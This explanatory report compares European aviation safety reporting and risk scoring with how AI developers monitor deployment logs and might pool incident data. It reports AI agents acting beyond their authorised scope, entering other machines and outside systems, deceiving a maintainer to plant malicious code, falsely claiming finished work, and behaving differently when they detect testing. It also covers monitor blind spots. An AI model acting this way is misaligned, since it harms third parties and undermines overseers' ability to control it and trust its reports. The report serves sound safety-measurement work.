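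The protection also depends on enforcement. Each country must designate a body to hear complaints from staff whose employers break the rules. The Commission found that 11 countries hadn't done so and opened proceedings against them. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew whether their country had such a body. Only seven countries had any arrangement between safety and judicial authorities about the use of reports.

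### Scoring the risk of one event

Every stored report needs a risk classification, which the national authority or EASA reviews using the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the scheme. It scores the worst accident that was likely to follow and how close the event came to it, regardless of what actually happened to the aircraft.

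If another airliner had been at 10,000 feet during the same altitude deviation, and the crew had climbed only after a resolution advisory, the likely accident would have been an airborne collision with more than 100 possible deaths. The severity would therefore be X, the highest of six letters.

To judge closeness, the analyst goes through eight barriers in order and finds the one that stopped the accident. Only that barrier and the later ones can count, and only if they hadn't failed. For this event, an analyst might reach the following result:

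| Barrier | Weight | Assessment | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 2. Planning | 2 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 4. Awareness and action by people | 2 | Before the stopping barrier | 0 |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 | Stopped the accident | 3 |
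| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to remain | 1 |
| 8. Low energy | 1 | Not applicable to collisions in the air | 0 |

The total, B, is 5. Halving B and rounding up gives a barrier score, b, of 3, so the event scores X3. The scheme colours this yellow, for elevated risk. Each score also has a numerical value so that scores can be summed across many events. For severity X the value is 10^(6 − b), which here is 1,000.

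If the pilots had noticed the wrong altitude before any alert, barrier 4 would have stopped the accident. The total would be 7, with a score of X4 and a value of 100. This seems sensible because the warning system would still have been available.

But the result is very sensitive to judgement. If the analyst decided that luck had already run out, the original total would fall from 5 to 4, and the event would become a red X2 with a value of 10,000, ten times higher because of one debatable point. A single X2 also counts as much as a hundred X4s, so a country's total risk for the year could depend heavily on how a few analysts scored a few events.

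The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) covers how authorities review the scores and convert scores from other schemes. EASA is also automating part of the work. Its *AI for Safety Data Management* describes software, scheduled for the second quarter of 2025, that would propose the accident type and potential loss of life, and lists proposals for the barriers as a further step. The barriers will probably be harder to automate because, although software can look up an aircraft's size, a pilot's short narrative may not reveal whether a late recovery was still possible.

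### Who can read the reports

All these reports go into the European Central Repository, which any aviation safety regulator or accident investigation authority in the EU can access in full online. In the United States, by contrast, FAA inspectors still couldn't see national trends from the pooled data in 2021. European authorities can be more open with one another because reporting is a legal duty, so an airline can't withdraw in protest.

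The right people may not notice a report even when they have access to it. When an event matters to another country, the authority that receives the report is supposed to alert that country as soon as possible. According to the Commission's evaluation, some authorities uploaded such reports without telling the country concerned.

Airlines, manufacturers, airports, researchers and others can ask for information from occurrence reports, and officials decide case by case. Individual pilots and controllers can ask too, but only about their own equipment, operations or field. Journalists and passengers are not among those who can ask, but each country publishes a yearly safety review with combined figures and may also publish anonymised reports.

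Reports in the repository are not fully anonymous. The regulation requires authorities to remove names and addresses, but the standard fields include the date, call sign and aircraft registration, which anyone with the airline's roster could use to identify the crew. Normally, only copies given to outsiders omit the airline's name and other revealing details. The Commission's evaluation noted that staff at small companies were especially easy to recognise.

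### Compulsory flight data monitoring

A European airline must monitor flight data from every aeroplane with a maximum takeoff mass above 27,000 kg. According to Bentley's *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Gap Analysis* (2020), the rule has been part of the EU's air operations regulation since October 2012, and airlines need a monitoring program to hold an operating certificate. Britain has the same rule, and the version in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* also requires the program to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. The Authority adds that an airline can't monitor only some of its aircraft above that mass.

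Because European airlines, unlike American ones, have no choice about monitoring, the protection is there mainly to win over the pilots.

The threshold covers jets such as the Airbus A320 and large turboprops such as the Dash 8 Q400, the type Colgan Air crashed near Buffalo. It excludes the Saab 340 (about 13,000 kg), one of the small turboprops missing from the US data. International standards now extend to some aircraft above 15,000 kg, depending on the number of seats, according to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *CAD 739 Flight Data Monitoring* (2025), but the Saab is too light for those as well.

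The European rule sets no exceedance thresholds, so it doesn't ensure good analysis.

### Data4Safety

Europe requires airlines to analyse their flight recordings but does not require them to pool the data. Participation in EASA's pooling program, Data4Safety, is voluntary. The program combines occurrence reports with flight recordings, air traffic data and weather data.

The program began with a feasibility study in 2015 and moved to a trial in 2017, according to EASA. The trial used a custom-built platform. According to the *Annual report 2023*, apparently published by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, EASA then switched to off-the-shelf tools and a new provider, and spent about a year writing the tender, with comments from the association. The new platforms entered service in mid-2024, and experts ran the first analyses on them that autumn or shortly before. ASIAS,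 by comparison, finished its first study within about a year of its launch.

Members meet in a general assembly. EASA's *2024* reports that the controllers' federation IFATCA has joined the pilots' association in the program. Before becoming a full member, an organisation goes through an assessment covering computing, legal questions and staff representatives. EASA's *D4S COSCAP SEA Introduction Briefing Data4Safety* (2025) lists the members as of March 2025, including airlines, national authorities, air traffic organisations and eight airports or airport groups, among them Munich, Copenhagen and Prague.

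EASA planned to move Data4Safety from development to full operation in 2026. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* made big data for managing safety risks a strategic priority, but that stated intent doesn't show that the program was fully operating. EASA expected to finish a complete revision of EPAS towards the end of that year. It is too early to judge Data4Safety by the hazards it has helped to remove.

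In handling proprietary data, Data4Safety differs from ASIAS most in who runs the program. Unlike MITRE, EASA is a regulator, and the national authorities that oversee airlines are also members of Data4Safety. European airlines and pilots therefore have to rely more on technical safeguards, legal agreements and their own representatives inside the program. They also had to accept a change of provider because of EU rules, whereas MITRE has held the US data since 2007.

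### More reports, but safer flying?

The Commission's evaluation covered 2015 to 2019. The repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 46%. Air passenger numbers grew more slowly, by 26% between 2014 and 2018. Consultants used the trend from 2009 to 2015 to forecast how many reports there would have been without the regulation, and the actual number was well above the forecast. The regulation very likely increased reporting, although there was no comparison group of countries without it.

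The increase may not have been steady. The stock of reports grew from 1,125,264 at the end of 2014 to 2,548,578 in 2019. Subtracting the annual figures for 2015 and 2019 from that growth leaves about 930,000 reports for 2016 to 2018, or 310,000 a year, more than in 2019. Either reporting peaked early or countries uploaded a backlog of old reports, though the two sets of figures came from different sources, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

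Crews still seem to leave many events on the list unreported. If European airlines made five million flights in 2019, probably an underestimate, the rates that Blajev and Curtis used imply about 170,000 landings from unstable approaches. That would equal more than half the number of reports of all kinds in the repository for that year, including bird strikes and engine faults. Some crews may reasonably have thought that their approach posed no significant risk, but a legal duty to report clearly doesn't make the number of reports equal the number of events.

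The quality figures are also limited evidence that reports improved. The evaluation found that reports were about 10% more complete than they would have been without the regulation, but it measured completeness by counting fields that weren't blank. The regulation lets staff enter "unknown", which may count as complete, and a filled field can still contain wrong information.

The evaluation found that national authorities spent so much time collecting and processing reports that they had little left to analyse them, and therefore took few corrective actions. At the industry workshop, 23 of 25 participants said it was unclear what happened to reports after authorities received them. People have less reason to write careful reports if they never hear back about earlier ones.

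The accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards. But it had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, and the evaluation couldn't separate the regulation's effect from that of other safety measures. The evaluation drew no firm conclusion about accidents, yet also found that the regulation had helped "to some extent", which may well be true, though the figures don't establish it. The European Commission (2021) led its announcement with this more favourable finding.

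The economic case is also weak. The evaluation claimed "considerably more benefits than costs", but its benefit-cost ratio was only 1.14. If the benefits were an eighth smaller, they would no longer cover the costs. Only 17 respondents completed the cost-benefit questionnaire.

Europe is in an unusually good position to measure how much of a rise in reports comes from better reporting. Recordings from heavy aircraft can show resolution advisories whether or not the crew reports them. If an airline's recordings contain 400 advisories in a year and its crews report 300, the crews are reporting 75%. If the recordings contain 400 again the next year and crews report 360, reporting has improved to 90% and the risk probably hasn't changed. An airline can make this comparison without identifying any pilots, and Data4Safety could make it across its members.

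A rule change may also raise the total soon. In May 2026 the Commission began consulting on a draft that would add drone events to the list of mandatory reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2026). If it takes effect, analysts will have to count drone reports separately to keep the airliner trend comparable with earlier years.

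## What would count as a warning event in AI deployment logs

An airline can count exceedances because it has a recording of each flight and a written rule for what its software should look for. AI developers also have a kind of recording, the deployment log, which shows what people asked an AI system to do, what it produced and what actions it took in real use. But developers have no agreed set of rules for searching these logs.

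The actions matter most for agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to run code, send messages or change files. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. A session is one continuous piece of work, made up of turns in which the user writes something and the system responds.

### What developers analyse now

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use its Claude models. *Clio* (2024) compares the system to Google Trends because it finds patterns across millions of conversations without anyone having to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, describes the steps. A language model briefly describes each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards the small ones, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.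 Finally, a language model grades each cluster's summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied similar methods to agents. Part of the study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Claude rated each call's risk from 1 to 10. A cluster of calls about moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8. Claude estimated that 73% of calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% took irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

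The other part covered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. Users who had completed about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has counted misbehaviour more directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracked 20 categories of it. A language model checked the final response in each conversation against a fixed definition. For some categories, it also read the reasoning that the original model had generated before answering. The largest sample was about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In every 100,000 responses, about 259 falsely claimed to have finished a task or answered a question, and about 207 misstated or invented a tool's results.

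The newest kind of analysis happens while the agent is still working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and took unwanted actions that the company's tests hadn't anticipated. OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that are acceptable individually can together produce something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users' decisions to continue or stop could be useful data because they label each alarm as false or real, although users in a hurry will probably dismiss some real ones.

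OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved before, so the test covered only known situations. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, but OpenAI gives no numbers. It also says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but not how many sessions that covers, so nobody outside can apply the 3/n rule. If there were 3,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

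### What the logs leave out

Clio's privacy rule drops clusters below a minimum size, which can hide rare events. Suppose a million conversations include 100 dangerous ones, 25 of each of four kinds. If each kind forms its own cluster and the minimum size is 50, Clio would drop all four clusters. Anthropic's study of agents had a similar minimum, so it would also miss anything that only a few customers were doing.

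The API data has a different gap, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. The tool calls are like descent rates from thousands of flights, with no way to tell which readings came from the same approach. Anthropic also can't tell whether a trade Claude ordered took place, or whether the customer's staff checked the agent's work before it took effect. It suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

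Williams and colleagues based their ChatGPT figures only on conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, temporary chats and any conversation with a file attached. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but they also remove much of the work in which an AI system could delete a file or contact a stranger. The published rates therefore mostly measure what ChatGPT wrote and provide little evidence about what agents did.

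Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that researchers outside the laboratories generally can't read production conversations or the models' raw reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the model that graded the responses, prediction errors for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

### Four candidate events

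A usable event needs a definition that two reviewers would apply in the same way, a scale of severity, and a denominator, which is the number of opportunities for the event to happen. Here are four candidates:

| Event | Definition | Denominator | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action outside authorised scope | The agent does something that its instructions forbid, or that nobody approved and no reasonable reading of the task requires | Sessions in which the agent has tools | Illustration, based on real cases |
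| Unapproved access to an outside system | The agent enters, or tries to enter, an account, machine or service that is not on the session's list of permitted systems | Hours of work with network access | Illustration, based on real cases |
| False report of completed work | The system claims to have completed the task or answered the question without doing so | Responses that report finished work | Definition from OpenAI's researchers; denominator is an illustration |
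| User reversal of a consequential action | The user undoes or repairs, or asks the agent to undo or repair, a change it made outside the conversation | Actions that change something outside the conversation | Illustration |

The severity grades below are all illustrations.

| Event | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside scope | Could affect only the user's own work, and is easy to undo | Could affect colleagues or shared systems | Could seriously harm people outside the organisation |
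| Outside access | Reads public information | Tries to enter a private system | Gets in and changes something, or takes private data |
| False report | The user can see the gap immediately | The user would have to check to find it | Someone could rely on it in a decision about health, safety or a large sum of money |
| Reversal | Takes minutes | Takes hours or loses some work | Cannot fully repair the damage |

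The same events can look very different depending on the denominator. Williams and colleagues divided false reports of completed work by all responses. If only a quarter of responses claim to have finished something, the rate among those is about 1%, four times the published figure. Anthropic's 0.8% for irreversible actions is a share of tool calls. If a session had 50 calls and irreversible ones were spread at random, 33% of sessions would contain at least one (1 − 0.992^50). Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower the share of sessions, but Anthropic can't check this for its API customers.

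User reversals are a better sign of trouble than interruptions, which developers already count. In Claude Code, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. But users only reverse an action if they notice a problem, so the count, like crew reports, misses problems nobody notices. Counting only actions that users undid would also miss the worst cases, which can't be undone, so the definition includes repairs, such as a second email apologising for the first.

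One action can also trigger several events. OpenAI's internal model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user told it to post the results only to Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit them to a public GitHub repository, and the model did that too, getting past restrictions that should have blocked it. This was both an action outside authorised scope and an unapproved access to an outside system. OpenAI then closed the submission, which was a third event, a reversal. The reversal was incomplete because other contestants had already read the submission, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Adding up the event counts would count this action three times, so the safest headline figure is the number of sessions with at least one event.

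The three examples of actions that OpenAI's new safeguards missed show why the severity scale should cover what could have happened. OpenAI judged all three to be low severity. In one, the agent opened a second coding session with a more permissive setting than it needed. In another, it explored its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. In the third, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out.

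On the illustrative scale, the attempt to enter colleagues' machines is grade 2 even though it failed. The kill command could be grade 1 or 2, depending on whether anyone else was using the machine. The timeout shouldn't lower the grade. Europe's aviation risk scheme likewise doesn't treat an altitude deviation as trivial just because the other aircraft happened to miss.

### Nineteen actions, ten runs or one incident

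The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a clear example of the counting problem in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

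AISI counted 19 separate actions but says they formed a few connected behaviours, most of them from one agent's sustained effort. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists everything as a single incident in *Supply chains*.

| What is counted | Number | Per 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | 15.6 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 | 8.2 |
| Incidents in the public catalogue | 1 | 0.8 |

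All three rows are correct. Actions are the best unit for working out what an agent did and in what order. But counting actions exaggerates how often things go wrong, because one persistent agent can add a dozen to the count, so runs are better for calculating a rate.

The rate also varied by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five remaining models took none in 44 runs.

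The ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The runs are therefore weaker evidence about the overall rate of 8.2% than ten unconnected runs would be. If they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 5% to 14%.

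Runs can also differ greatly in length. Most turns in Claude Code last less than a minute, but Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised AISI's technical report, reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the worst case. An agent that works that long has far more opportunities to do something wrong, which is the reason to measure outside access per hour.

The test also shows how hard it is to define a warning event. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people. A rule that counted only breaches of explicit instructions would have flagged nothing. Neither would a rule against using unapproved systems, because the agents were allowed to use effectively the whole internet. Only the clause about what the task reasonably requires covers these actions, and it depends on a reviewer's judgement. AISI now plans finer controls on which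 parts of the network an agent can reach, which should prevent some events and would make the rest easier to define.

### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

AISI's 8% figure for agents attacking strangers describes its own test, and AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the models weren't commercially available in that form. The task was hard, and in a number of runs the instructions wrongly implied that it had no solution within the intended scope. That error doesn't fully explain the attacks, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters.

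Let w be the share of real sessions that resemble the test. The rate in deployment is then

w × (rate in sessions like the test) + (1 − w) × (rate in all other sessions).

The first term would contribute about 8 events per million sessions if one real session in 10,000 resembled the test, and about one event per 12 million sessions if one in a million did. The test estimates only one of the three numbers in the formula. A developer could estimate w from its logs by counting sessions with open network access, no filters and a task the agent has repeatedly failed to complete.

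### Most alerts about rare events would be false

As with anomaly detection in flight data, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 sessions contain a real event. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. A reviewer then gets about 1,090 sessions, of which about 8% contain a real event.

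In general, if a share p of sessions contain an event, and the detector has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the share of flagged sessions that are real is

sp / [sp + f(1 − p)].

The assumed sensitivity may be realistic. Willison notes that a feature of Claude Code that checks actions automatically would have failed to prevent 11% of the cases in one set of Anthropic's results, though blocking an action isn't quite the same as flagging a session. With the same detector, the results depend almost entirely on how common the event is:

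| Real events per million sessions | Real events flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 2,591 | 2,332 | 997 | 70% |

The last row uses the rate of false reports of completed work in GPT-5.4's responses, treating each response as a session. A company could monitor these false reports with today's methods. But to find a one-in-a-million event, it would have to review about a thousand false alarms.

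Even with an 8% hit rate, a large developer could review all 1,090 flagged sessions, which would take about 270 hours at 15 minutes each. A second detector could reduce that work by checking the flagged sessions first. If it passed 90% of the real events and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would get 81 real events and 10 false alarms. But two language models given the same transcript will probably make some of the same mistakes. If the second one passed 20% of the false alarms, reviewers would get 200 of them, and only 29% of their cases would be real.

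Trends are harder to interpret. If the number of real events doubled, the detector would flag 90 more sessions. If its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because a new model writes in a slightly different style, it would flag 100 more. A chart of alerts would look almost the same in both cases. To distinguish a rise in real events from a rise in false positives, reviewers could check a random 200 alerts each month. They would normally find about 17 real events, or about 31 if real events had doubled.

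Measuring the detector's sensitivity is harder still, because someone has to find the events it missed. In this example, it missed 10 events among nearly 999,000 unflagged sessions. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those sessions at random would have a 90% chance of finding none. Replaying known failures, as OpenAI did, takes much less work, but it shows how well the detector catches new failures only if they look like the old ones.

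Some events are too rare to detect reliably in a sample of logs. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

### Agents have no standard approach path

A threshold for descent rate works because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft down similar paths to a runway. AI sessions have much less in common. Deleting 300 files could be a disaster in one session and what the user asked for in another. Software that looked for unusual behaviour would be as likely to flag a user with unusual habits as an agent doing something dangerous.

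A developer can avoid some of this by defining events against what the user allowed, as the first two candidates do, because it then doesn't need to know what is typical. That requires a record of what the user allowed, which is often vague. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Someone who has switched off the approval prompts hasn't necessarily agreed to everything the agent might do. If products asked for a short list of permitted systems at the start of each session, the log could include that list, and the developer could compare the agent's actions with it.

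Developers could also compare similar sessions, as airlines compare approaches to the same airport. Otherwise the mix of users can mislead them, as the mix of airports can in an airline benchmark. At the interruption rates Anthropic found, the overall rate would rise from 5.8% to 7.4% if experienced users' share of turns grew from 20% to 60%, even if nobody behaved differently.

Coding is the obvious place to start because it accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample and its results are relatively easy to test.

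### New models every few months

An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, whereas OpenAI's samples cover four successive models in under eight months. Behaviour can change sharply between models, so an old baseline can suddenly become useless. For example, ChatGPT misstated or invented tool results in 65 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 and 207 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

Unlike airlines, AI developers can run the same situation again with a different model. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an older model, removed its last response and had the new model answer instead. For misstated tool results, this method predicted a rate of 198 per 100,000, close to the actual 207. It badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000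 and the actual rate was 35.2, probably because the simulation didn't reproduce the real software closely enough.

When a rate changed by at least half, the method usually predicted the direction correctly. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers improved the method after the release and completed the forecasts then, before looking at the results they were predicting.

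Rates can also change a lot while the model stays the same. In the earlier deployments, week-to-week variation was often larger than the difference between successive models, though OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks. A developer that compares one week before a release with one week after could easily attribute an ordinary fluctuation to the new model.

### Models that behave differently when watched

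AI models may behave differently in tests, just as pilots may fly more carefully with an observer in the cockpit. OpenAI has acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in each group of standard tests. It mislabelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and many of those seem to have been homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

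This is a good argument for studying logs, because searching last month's conversations can't change how the model behaved in them. But a model could still behave differently if it can infer that developers monitor real use too, and developers would then have no unwatched behaviour for comparison. Interrupting a session also reveals the monitoring. To test whether awareness of monitoring changes behaviour, developers could mention it in the instructions for a random half of low-risk sessions, keep the actual safeguards the same in both halves, and compare the event rates.

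Log analysis could miss deception because graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise it. Williams and colleagues think this approach generally works for now, but warn that future models' reasoning may become harder to read or may stop revealing their intentions. Graders could still count events based on actions, such as entering a system that isn't on the list.

### Do minor events lead to serious harm?

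The most serious objection is that these events may not be precursors of serious harm. Airlines know that runway excursions are many times more likely after an unstable approach than after a stable one. The studies by OpenAI and Anthropic count or classify behaviour, but they don't show that serious harm is more likely to follow when a user or session has many minor events. A false report that a task is finished may be only an annoyance. If so, a developer could halve the number of false reports without making a catastrophe less likely.

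It is sometimes obvious without statistics how an event could lead to harm. AISI's agent had written the malicious code and submitted it, and needed only a person's approval. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This argument is convincing for attempted intrusions, where little more has to happen before harm occurs, but much less so for false reports, which could lead to harm only if someone relied on them for something important.

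OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. This suggests that the events reflect something lasting about a model, but OpenAI gives no figures, and "more safely" may only mean that the models had fewer events of the same kind.

A developer could test whether actions outside authorised scope are linked to serious harm by comparing sessions that ended in harm with similar sessions that did not. Suppose 8 of 20 sessions that ended in serious data loss or a security breach contained an earlier action of this kind, compared with only 40 of 2,000 harmless sessions. That difference, 40% against 2%, would be strong evidence that such actions are worth counting. The reviewers would have to read both groups without knowing how the sessions ended, because people who know about a disaster look harder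 for its causes. One company may also not have 20 harmful sessions to study.

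## Pooling deployment data across AI developers

If one AI company has too few harmful sessions to study, several companies might have enough between them. Pooled data could also show whether a problem comes from one model or from something that many developers do, such as the way they test agents. US airlines created ASIAS for much the same reasons. An equivalent for AI would need:

- a trusted holder, which neither competes with the developers nor punishes them;
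- event definitions that every developer applies in the same way;
- denominators, such as the number of sessions;
- limits on who may use the data and for what;
- a body that can act on the findings.

Several organisations collect or exchange reports of AI incidents, but none has announced that it pools routine telemetry, meaning measurements from every session, including uneventful ones.

### What developers and governments already share

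AI developers share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025, they agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. They have shared material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. An agent mistakenly deleting a customer's files doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the agreement works in practice.

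MITRE, which holds the ASIAS data, also runs an AI Incident Sharing program. MITRE says that anyone can submit an incident and that a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. The report format comes from STIX, a standard for describing cyberattacks. MITRE (2024) wanted reports to cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. Those details suit an attack on an AI system better than an incident the system caused itself. The largest developers also had little part in setting up the program. SecurityWeek lists the organisations that worked on it. Many are banks and security firms, and Microsoft is the only Forum member on the list.

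California and the EU both require developers to report some incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. California officials said that even this incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other.

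In October 2026 three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test agents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, and a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). These definitions are progress, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The agencies ask developers to report both kinds of event to NIST and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

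Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page White House accord of September 2026, in which Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to agree on event definitions.

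| Arrangement | Carries incident reports? | Carries routine telemetry? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Partly: vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | None announced |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Yes, voluntary | No |
| California and EU law | Yes, mandatory above a threshold | No |
| US agencies' practices of October 2026 | Yes, voluntary, including near misses | No |
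| White House accord | No | No |

Governments may not yet be able to specify what telemetry deployed AI systems should produce. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, describe the methods and vocabulary for monitoring these systems as still in their early stages. NIST now plans to study how logging should change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

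Nobody can say how common incidents are. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and gives the writer's own tally as over 80. Axios's *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* reported that some of those were ordinary internal security exercises. The three counts probably use different definitions of an incident, and none comes with the number of runs.

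### What the 2026 incidents would have looked like in a pool

Similar things went wrong at several AI companies within months of each other in 2026, so those incidents are a good test of whether pooling data would have helped. Anthropic, Google and Meta each said that their AI had hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

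The earliest known case is from January, when Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target in a hacking exercise, making the task impossible. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents, but missed this one. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

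In June an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

Two other cases involved web forms. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the police site marked the tip as spam (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026).

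The dates for Anthropic's first three disclosures come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage of the attack.

| Event | Developer | When it happened | When the developer found it | When others learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
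| Hacking exercise with unintended internet access | Anthropic | January | August | September |
| Breaches of three organisations | Anthropic | From April | By late July | July 30 |
| Breach by a Gemini model | Google | May | By about September | About September |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | May and August | By October | October |
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | June | August | September 10 (government), September 23 (public) |
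| Hugging Face | OpenAI | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| False police tip | Anthropic | July 18 | About September 28 | By October 10 |

A pool of incident reports could have saved a lot of time, but only after someone found the first incident. If four developers each had one undiscovered breach and a 10% chance of noticing it in any month, each would take ten months on average to find its breach alone. If the first to notice warned the others, the warning would come after about three months, because the chance that at least one of them notices in a given month is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%.

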